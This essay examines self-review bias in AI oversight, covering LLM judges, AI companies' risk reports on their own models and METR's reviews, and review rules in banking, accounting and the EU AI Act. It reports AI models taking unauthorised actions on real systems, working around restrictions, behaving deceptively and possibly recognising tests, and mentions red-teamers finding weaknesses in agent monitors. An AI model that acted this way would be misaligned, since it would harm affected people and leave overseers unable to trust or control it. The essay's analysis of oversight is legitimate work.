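### Judges from rival families

Two other studies from 2026 compared judges from different model families and got different results. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions and then judge pairs of answers. To separate bias from quality, they used only pairs that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the judge chose the same answer twice. Their measure of bias was

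bias = rate of choosing own answer − rate of choosing a given answer by another model

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

Subtracting the baseline removes only part of a judge's general preferences for style, though Yang and colleagues say it removes them. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will choose its own unusually often, and the baseline does not fully correct for this because it averages over everyone else's long and short answers. Some of the positive results could therefore have the same explanation as Claude Haiku's preference for documentation. The negative results could come from a model that prefers a style it does not usually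 write in.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) compared records of coding sessions by agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models judged the same pairs of sessions on five aspects, such as the final result and how pleasant the agent was to work with. They picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred its own family's agent, and in 5% each preferred the other's.

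Half of the net effect came from pleasantness, the most subjective aspect. In all 11 choices where the judges split on it, each favored the agent from its own model family. On the final result, each judge favored its own family's agent in 7 splits and the other family's in 3. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias mainly affected close decisions.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. Podivilov and colleagues measured the two judges' combined bias, and the same pattern could appear if GPT-5.5 alone had favoured its own family. Unlike the coding tests, neither study had an independent record of who was right.

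The evidence for a bias is therefore strongest when a model must rate the quality or safety of something it has just done. The evidence is weak when the model only has to accept or reject a specific, checkable correction. When models choose between finished pieces without knowing who wrote them, the result depends on the judge and the style of the work.

### What a fresh context leaves out

Starting a new conversation is an easy defence against self-attribution bias, but the reviewer may lose information needed for the review. A fresh copy of the coding agent has no record of which approaches the first copy tried, or what the engineer asked for halfway through, unless someone provides it. Including the first copy's confident summary could bring some of the bias back.

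Giving the reviewer the evidence itself is safer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents write 117 research papers and then review all of them, including their own. The reviewing agents could read the code and experimental logs but not change them. On average, they scored the papers 0.42 to 0.86 points lower than an automated reviewer that saw only the paper, with the gap depending on which agent had written it. The reviewers also differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due to their access to evidence. But the researchers checked the papers and confirmed that many reported numbers or methods that did not match the code and logs, which a reviewer could not have discovered from the text alone.

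A fresh context also cannot remove mistakes that the model makes in every conversation. If the coding agent misunderstands how the payment system rounds currencies, a new copy will probably misunderstand it too, which matters when choosing an AI reviewer.

### Escalation alone and in pairs

The experiments on self-review vary who produced the work but leave out who will answer for it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* comes closer to testing the effect of that responsibility. It adapted Staw's investment problem for OpenAI's o4-mini and ran 6,500 trials.

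In the version closest to Staw's, the model gave a failing division slightly less of the second $20 million when it had chosen that division itself ($4.65 million) than when a predecessor had ($5.18 million), which is the opposite of escalation.

The model that had made the first choice also read that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. This resembles accountability, and might explain why the model was slightly more cautious. But because the researchers varied the choice and the scrutiny together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Choosing the division may have made the model more generous, and the scrutiny may have more than offset this.

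In 500 trials as an adviser, the model never endorsed a vice president's plan to put more money into a failing division. Strangely, it endorsed moving money to the other division in 86% of trials when the funded division was doing well, but in only 13% when the funded division was doing badly. Its refusals to back the failing division may therefore reflect something other than good financial sense.

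Two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division before a final decision. They escalated their commitment to the division in 46.2% of trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. If this result holds up, adding a second copy of a model to a discussion could make a bad decision more likely.

The figures need checking, however. The paper reports that the consumer products division received an average of 46.2% of the money in one group and 99.2% in the other, but 48.7% across both. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should have been about 73%.

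When acting as a single decision maker, the model escalated most in the role of a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. The executive, whose stock options depended on the division, also faced a divorce, a child's tuition fees and possible job loss. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

The experiment had no control group without these pressures, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The stock options gave the character a financial reason to support the division, apart from any wish to justify past decisions. The model may also have been writing what such an executive would plausibly do, as it would in a novel. A company that gives its reviewing model a detailed career and a personal stake could get similar behaviour, but the experiment is weak evidence about a model that receives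 only the code and a request to check it.

### Whether a model can answer for the result

It is unclear whether a language model can be accountable. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for applications built on language models, draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's description of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, judge the answers against standards and impose consequences.

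A model can satisfy some of these conditions. It can explain a verdict, and an engineer can question and judge the explanation. A company can also retrain or withdraw the model. But the model has no salary, licence or career to lose, and unless the company gives it a memory, its next conversation begins without any record of the mistake. Nobody knows whether retraining or withdrawal matters to a model as dismissal matters to a person. For now, people still bear the losses when a company "holds its AI accountable".

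Lerner and Tetlock's definition of accountability requires only that people expect to have to justify themselves, and that expectation may be enough to cause bias. A prompt can describe it, and a model trained on human writing might respond to it even if nobody ever asks for a justification.

Training could also give a model something similar to the penalties that set a reviewer's threshold. If developers penalised misses nine times as heavily as false alarms, a well-trained model should block work that has more than a 10% chance of containing a fault. It would do this without expecting blame, so a company might get the strictness it wants from a model that is not accountable in any ordinary sense.

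In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether stakes described in a prompt affect a reviewing model. They asked three models to label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. In some prompts, they told the reviewer that models with low scores would face retraining or permanent removal. In another, they told it that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. These consequences applied to the model under review, not to the reviewer.

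The warning about millions of users made DeepSeek-R1 more lenient, although the researchers had expected it to make judges stricter. The model's rate of flagging subtly harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, the largest move towards leniency in their main results. A keyword search of its written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the stakes. If a company asked this judge to explain a verdict, its reasoning might therefore omit something that had influenced the verdict.

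The overall effect was much smaller. Averaged over the judges, prompts and types of answer in the detailed results, the rate of unsafe verdicts fell by about 2.7 percentage points on the HarmBench questions and about 0.5 points on the WildGuard questions. The judges also flagged fewer of HarmBench's safe answers, so part of the change came from their being less strict in general.

The neutral prompt was a single sentence, while the others added a passage marked as important. Without an irrelevant control passage, it is hard to know whether the judges responded to the consequences or to the extra text. If they responded to the extra text, that would help explain why threats and rewards pushed them in the same direction.

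### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have told an AI reviewer that it will answer for its verdicts and then measured how well it finds faults. The tools for one already exist. Researchers could take patches whose correctness they know from automatic tests, and have a model review its own patches and another model's, both in fresh conversations and as follow-up questions. Before each review, the model would read one of these texts:

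| Text before the review | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model's usual behaviour |
| An irrelevant note of similar length | Whether any added text changes the verdict |
| An instruction to block work with more than a 10% chance of a fault | Whether knowing the company's preference is enough |
| A statement that the model will answer for failures in work it passes | Outcome accountability for misses |
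| A statement that it will answer for delays to sound work | Outcome accountability for false alarms |
| A statement that an expert will examine how it checked | Process accountability |

The instruction about a 10% chance is an important control. A model told "you will answer for failures" may become stricter simply because the wording implies that the company wants strict review. Only a change beyond what the plain instruction produces would suggest that accountability itself has an effect.

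The researchers should record ratings as well as verdicts, so they can calculate the AUROC for each version. With about 200 faulty patches in each condition, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%. They would need a similar number of sound patches to measure false alarms.

They could also make the accountability real. After each batch of reviews, an engineer could show the model its misses and ask it to justify them, and the model could keep a record of the exchange for the next batch. A second group would receive the same list of misses without being asked to justify them. If both groups improved equally, the feedback would explain the improvement, and the company could skip asking for justifications.

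The most informative comparison would be between a model's ratings of its own patches and its ratings of another model's. If accountability for failures lowered all ratings equally, a company could get the same result by moving its cut-off. If it mainly lowered the ratings of the model's own broken patches, it would be counteracting self-attribution bias. If it raised the ratings of the model's own patches, the model would be defending its work more strongly because it was accountable for it, as people did in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment once they had committed to a position.

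## AI companies assessing their own models

The company that develops an AI model usually also writes the main assessment of its risks. It earns money by releasing the model and takes much of the blame if the model does harm. Its staff have spent months building the model and may have approved similar ones before. An engineer who reviews a coding agent's work has the same stakes, but a company's misjudgment can affect millions of people.

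No experiment has tested whether a company's stake in the outcome biases its verdict on its own models. The existing evidence is directly about AI, but it is limited to outsiders' reviews of company assessments and cases in which companies held back a model or reported its faults.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risks from the models it had by mid-July. One section covers the risk of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

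Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its argument about misalignment. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities. It also thinks they are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that is unknown and affects their behaviour generally. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, or in ways Anthropic already knows about, the company expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe.

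Anthropic gives four reasons for calling unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarial training processes, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of them. It says each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if one could be wrong without the others being wrong too. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, which depends on tests similar to the current ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

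Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. This was not an independent check, because Anthropic had trained the reviewer.

### METR's reading

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

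Two reviewers who agree on a rating for different reasons may disagree sharply about the next model. In this invented example, a company and an outside reviewer give the same overall estimate:

| | Company | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is severely misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if the safeguards failed | 10% | 0.5% |
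| Chance that the safeguards would fail | 25% | 50% |
| Overall risk (the three multiplied) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Overall risk if a more capable model raises the second figure to 50% | 0.25% | 5% |

For the more capable model, the reviewer's estimate is 20 times the company's, although neither has changed its mind about misalignment or safeguards.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods is how much a clean test result proves. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned before testing, and the tests never flag a model that isn't. If the tests detect 95% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they detect only half, it lowers the chance to about 5%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and a company that designed the tests has a reason to believe it is high. The same question was the main disagreement in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's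 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding the examples, the omission made the safeguards look better to the public than to METR.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions. In the two earlier reviews of 2026, Anthropic was revising its reports while METR assessed them, so the revised versions may contain part of its response to criticism.

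METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusions before while objecting to the evidence. In its first such review, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage was low but had one main disagreement. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic about the risk from models that automate AI research, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion.

By November, that second risk had become harder to dismiss. In its August report, Anthropic said, with less confidence than before, that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem when that pace doubles. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

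This comparison is more informative than the one on misalignment because METR saw more evidence. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not whether its staff had chosen the most reassuring evidence. For the November review, Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data. METR still did not reject the overall conclusion, but the remaining disagreement is the kind one would expect if Anthropic's stake in the outcome had influenced its judgment. When the evidence is unclear, a company has more reason than an outsider to say that its model has not yet crossed the threshold.

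### A shelved model and disclosed incidents

Companies sometimes reach verdicts that cost them money. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

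This shows that an owner can block its own product, but not that OpenAI's threshold was right. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers would dislike a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with a better model nearly ready loses less by blocking the current one. A harder test would be whether a company blocks a profitable model whose faults customers would not notice.

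Anthropic's reports on its own incidents are strict, but they also show the limits of that strictness. In July, the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier search for incidents had missed some records. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among the missed records. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding any further incidents of similar or worse severity. Preparing for an outside review therefore exposed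 a gap in the company's own search before the outsiders had reviewed the material. A model checking records from models of its own kind might share their blind spots, although the wider search did find the four known incidents again.

Anthropic judged the models' behaviour in these incidents to be misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. But its earlier letter to Congress had blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The letter is included in a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later retreated from that position, blaming poor operational security as well as two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do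 harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The letter may show a company interpreting its own failure leniently for an audience with power over it, or Anthropic may have changed its view as it learned more. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

In a separate incident with a different cause, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this first, on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the company published its own investigation in October alongside an independent one. Readers could therefore compare the company's account with an outsider's.

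Also in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

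Anthropic also disclosed some weaknesses that outsiders might never have discovered. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points to an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights a case in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. He thinks the company revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. These admissions are evidence against a policy of simply hiding faults, but outsiders cannot know how many faults a company found and kept to itself.

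### Reasons to be strict

A company may report a fault because it expects someone else to reveal it. Let D be what disclosure costs the company, H what it costs if someone else exposes the fault first, and r the chance of that happening. If silence costs nothing unless someone exposes the fault, a self-interested company discloses it when

r × H > D

A problem exposed by a successor did the Argentine loan officers roughly two to four and a half times as much damage as one they reported themselves. If the same ratios applied to an AI company, disclosing a problem would do less expected damage than hiding it once the chance of exposure rose above 50% at the low ratio, or 22% at the high one. The actual damage may be very different, but letting outsiders read a company's records raises the chance of exposure.

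Concern for reputation can lead a company toward caution or toward release. Mowshowitz quotes a reply to Calvin in which Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", where a responsible company raises standards across the industry. Amodei points to costly decisions such as delaying a Mythos model and installing strong safeguards against biological misuse. He also argues that the strategy works much better if the company is at the frontier. Anyone who believes this has sincere reasons both to be careful and to keep releasing competitive models. The second reason could bias a risk assessment even if its writers care only about safety.

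Regulators can also encourage strictness, because a company that hides problems invites tighter rules. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But a company that hopes to influence new laws has a reason to make an incident look like a simple technical mistake, as Anthropic's letter to Congress did.

Legal liability also gives AI companies conflicting incentives. By late October, Anthropic had filed the documents it needed to sell shares to the public, and American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about material risks, which is a reason to admit known faults. But in court, a written warning can show that a company knew about a danger and released the model anyway. Mock jurors blamed radiologists more when an AI had flagged the disease they missed, and jurors might also blame a company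 more if it had ignored its own safety staff. A company could reduce this risk by fixing faults, but also by not looking for them.

### The terms of outside review

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. Outsiders can instead study the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

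Anthropic cannot veto these evaluators' reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to the company's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

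The amount of access and control has varied widely from one review to the next:

| Review | What the outsiders could use | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of testing | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but did neither |
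| METR on the pace of AI research, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about the pace of AI research. Anthropic told the reviewers that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, because the best evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show a competitor how to do it.

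METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It used a table to describe the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the argument has gaps, but they have to trust METR about what was left out. The redactions need not be so extensive. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, almost none of the redacted information was important to the conclusions.

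The companies still choose their reviewers. Anthropic invited METR but declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

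Gyges (2026) answers no to his title's question, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from reviewing Anthropic.

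METR depends less on Anthropic's money than Gujarat's auditors did on money from the factories that paid them. According to METR (2026), its agreement for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation was unpaid, and METR's *Updates* lists funding commitments of about $71 million. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they review or depend on it financially.

But METR does depend on the company for access. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, and said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident in its assessment. An evaluator that loses this access may have little left to evaluate. In the reviewer's threshold, this possible loss is part of Cb, the personal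 cost of an unfavourable verdict.

METR's blunt criticism in October suggests that the risk of losing access has not silenced it. Expelling a well-known evaluator after a bad review would also hurt the company, which gives METR some protection. Working with several companies gives it more, since losing access to one would not end its work. The protection is weakest if every company dislikes the same kind of finding.

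### Inferring bias from two readings

When a company and an outside reviewer disagree, either could be biased. METR's staff, for example, may be reluctant to offend people they know. They may also see more danger than there is, because METR exists to find out whether developers might lose control of AI. As with the bank loans, the disagreement alone does not show whether the company or the reviewer is wrong.

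Agreement between the reviewers doesn't prove that they are accurate either, because both may have used the same incomplete evidence. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that a rating of "low" was correct. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1% in each of five reporting periods, the chance that none occurred would still be 95% (0.99⁵). A company that underestimated the risk tenfold would probably look as accurate as one that estimated it correctly.

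The published record may also be unrepresentative. When a company can veto reviews, outsiders see only the reviews it allowed, and companies choose which faults to disclose, except those that someone else finds first. A harsh published review or a long list of admitted faults therefore doesn't show how the company treats the average problem.

Smaller, checkable claims are more useful for detecting bias. METR's publications describe two three-week attempts to get past the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. A METR employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March, and a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a number of new ones at OpenAI in October. The companies had missed real weaknesses, and they could confirm these without waiting for a catastrophe.

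Even these results do not show that ownership caused the misses, because almost any expert who spends three weeks attacking a complex system may find something new. To test whether ownership was the cause, a company could give one of its own teams the same time, access and instructions as the outsiders, and have both teams rate the seriousness of every weakness before seeing each other's results. If the insiders found as many weaknesses but rated them as less serious, they would probably be too lenient. If they found fewer, they might be looking in the wrong places, and stricter standards would not help.

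## Staffing human and AI review roles

The people who know an AI system best have usually built it, chosen it or promised somebody that it would work. A company that wants reviewers with no stake in the result therefore has to exclude some of its best-informed staff. For example, the engineer who deployed a coding agent could review its changes, a colleague could review them instead, or the colleague could recheck some of the engineer's reviews. The best arrangement depends on how much the engineer knows that the colleague doesn't, and how much of that the engineer can pass on.

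### Why an owner might review best

The engineer who owns the work knows what it is for. A coding agent can write a change that passes every test but does the wrong thing, such as sending refunds to a card the customer has cancelled. A colleague who sees only the code may have no reason to object. The owner also remembers what has failed before and which odd-looking lines are deliberate. This knowledge helps the owner tell good changes from bad ones, and a company that gives the review to a less informed colleague cannot make up for its loss by asking them to be stricter.

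American bank regulators accept part of this argument. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) is the agency's version of 2011 guidance on the statistical models that banks use to approve loans and measure risk. It describes a model's users as a source of useful criticism, because they know the business and want the model to work. It also accepts that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation (checking that a model works as intended).

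Owners also have more reason to make an effort. If the payment system fails at the weekend, the engineer has to answer for it, while a colleague who approved the change as a favour may lose almost nothing. Suppose the colleague would lose 1 unit through embarrassment by passing a fault, and 1 unit through an argument with the engineer by blocking sound work. Under the reviewer's threshold rule, the colleague blocks only when the chance of a fault is above 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The engineer who owned the deadline had a threshold of 25%, so the colleague is the more lenient reviewer here despite having less at stake. Loan officers at the bank Guettler studied monitored borrowers more when the officers' own bonuses were at risk, which suggests that removing a reviewer's stake can also remove a reason to check the work.

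A second reviewer can make the owner less careful too. An engineer who knows a colleague will check their changes may only skim them, and the colleague may assume the engineer has read them properly. In Skitka's flight simulator study, adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors.

However, an owner worries only about failures that would hurt the owner. The FDIC warns that people who use a model tend to examine the parts that affect their own pay or results, and rarely question an output that benefits them. An engineer might study a change that slows the checkout page but accept one that makes the sales figures look better.

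### What an outsider adds

An outsider has no earlier approval to defend and, if someone else owns the deadline, no release to protect. An outsider can also catch mistakes that have nothing to do with motives. Suppose the engineer asked the agent to delete inactive accounts, meaning those nobody had logged into for two years, and the agent deleted accounts that had made no purchases. The engineer may see "inactive" in the agent's summary and assume the agent understood it the same way. An outsider doesn't know what the engineer meant, so they are more likely to ask what "inactive" means.

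Outsiders also make mistakes. New chiefs of Indian banks set aside more money for bad loans but didn't clearly get better at predicting them, so a newcomer may be stricter without being more accurate. Similarly, a colleague who doesn't understand the payment system may block whatever looks unfamiliar.

The choice between an owner and an outsider therefore depends partly on whether the owner's knowledge can be written down. The engineer can easily list the purpose of a change, its requirements and the incidents it might repeat, but a feel for which parts of the code tend to break together is harder to write down. If the written part is enough, the company can give it to an outsider and lose little. Otherwise, the company is better off keeping the engineer as a reviewer and adding an outside check.

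The engineer's notes should contain facts and no opinion on whether the change is sound. The outsider should also record a verdict before seeing the engineer's, as radiologists might read a scan before seeing the AI's answer.

### What each person answers for

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose dividing oversight of AI into at least three layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual errors as they happen, a system designer watches for declining performance across many cases, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. They argue that an organisation must assign these roles explicitly, because oversight doesn't arise by itself.

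Their framework divides the work mainly by what each person monitors. A stake in the outcome adds the question of what each person gains or loses from a verdict. For the coding agent, a company could divide the roles like this:

| Role | Who could hold it | What they answer for | What would distort their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The engineer or a product manager | Failures and delays together | Answering only for the release date |
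| Reviewer | A colleague the owner did not pick | Accurate verdicts and a record of the checks | A bonus tied to the release, or blame only for misses |
| Checker of the reviewer | Someone outside both their teams | Re-examining a sample and reporting the results | Depending on the reviewer or owner for promotion |
| Judge of disputes | A manager who bears the cost of both kinds of error | A written reason for each decision | Having chosen the agent |

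The reviewer should answer for false alarms as well as misses. If the reviewer faces no penalty for blocking sound work, the threshold is 0/(0 + Cm) = 0, and a self-interested reviewer blocks anything that carries any risk. The company can avoid this by scoring the reviewer's verdicts on items whose correct answers it knows, with penalties that reflect its own losses, such as nine points for a miss and one for a false alarm. The reviewer then answers for the accuracy of the verdict, but not for whether the product succeeds or happens to survive a fault.

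The reviewer also needs enough influence to stop a release. If the engineer can overrule the reviewer at will, the engineer still makes the final decision. But a reviewer with an absolute veto may block a release without knowing how much harm the delay would do. Sending disputes to a manager solves both problems only if the manager has no earlier decision to defend. The company should also record how disputed changes turn out, whichever way the manager decides.

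Someone must check the reviewer, and someone else may then have to check that person. The company can keep this chain short if it knows which changes contain faults. Anyone can then count how many the reviewer caught, so a further layer of experts would add little.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have separated these roles for longer than AI companies have. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) built its approach on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally be people who did not develop the model, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it passes.

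SR 11-7 let developers and users do some validation themselves, provided that an independent person reviewed it critically and carried out additional checks. The FDIC version adds that a bank should judge independence by actions and outcomes, not only by who reports to whom. It also recommends tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations, which is a form of process accountability.

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge but asks for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" where the old text asked for validators without a stake. It says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. Banks therefore have more freedom to let developers validate their own models, although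 the guidance still tells them to watch for conflicts of interest between developers and validators.

This change has a reasonable basis, because a separate department that approves whatever it receives protects nobody. But measuring the rigour of a review takes more effort than checking who reports to whom. A bank that drops the separation without measuring how well its validators find faults gives up a crude safeguard without replacing it.

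Under SR 26-2, a bank's internal auditors check the work of its model validators. They assess whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective, generally without repeating the validation. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so it doesn't cover a bank's coding agent. Banks must work out suitable controls for such systems themselves. The OCC said in April that the three banking regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI.

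### Self-review in accounting

The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, lists self-review among five threats to an accountant's judgment. The threat is that accountants may not properly evaluate earlier work they rely on if they or someone else in their firm did it. For example, a firm might value a client's property and then audit accounts that contain its own valuation.

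The code is strictest about clients in which the public has a large interest, such as listed companies and banks. A firm that audits such a client may not provide it with another service that might create a self-review threat to the audit. For other audit clients, the code allows some services if the firm can reduce the threat to an acceptable level. The firm might use separate staff for the service and the audit, or ask someone who took part in neither to review the work.

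The code concerns human accountants, but its definition is useful for AI review because it includes work by colleagues. By that definition, moving a review from the engineer to a teammate does not remove the threat, since both work for the same employer and may share a manager. In the Angelovski experiment, employees who had hired nobody still favoured their manager's pick, which gives some support for this caution.

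### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but it addresses the reviewer's stake less than the banking and accounting rules do. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, that may contain high-risk AI. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer.

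The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires the overseer to be independent. A recruitment manager who chose a hiring system, and whose bonus depends on filling jobs quickly, could lawfully oversee it with the right training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act therefore doesn't address the bias of an overseer who wants the system to succeed.

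Article 14 comes closest to separating roles in its rules on remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that one of the two may be the person operating the system, and the rule doesn't require the other to be an outsider.

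According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems for most uses in Annex III normally check their own compliance without a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have approved to assess systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes how the provider itself verifies its quality management, examines its technical documents and checks its design process.

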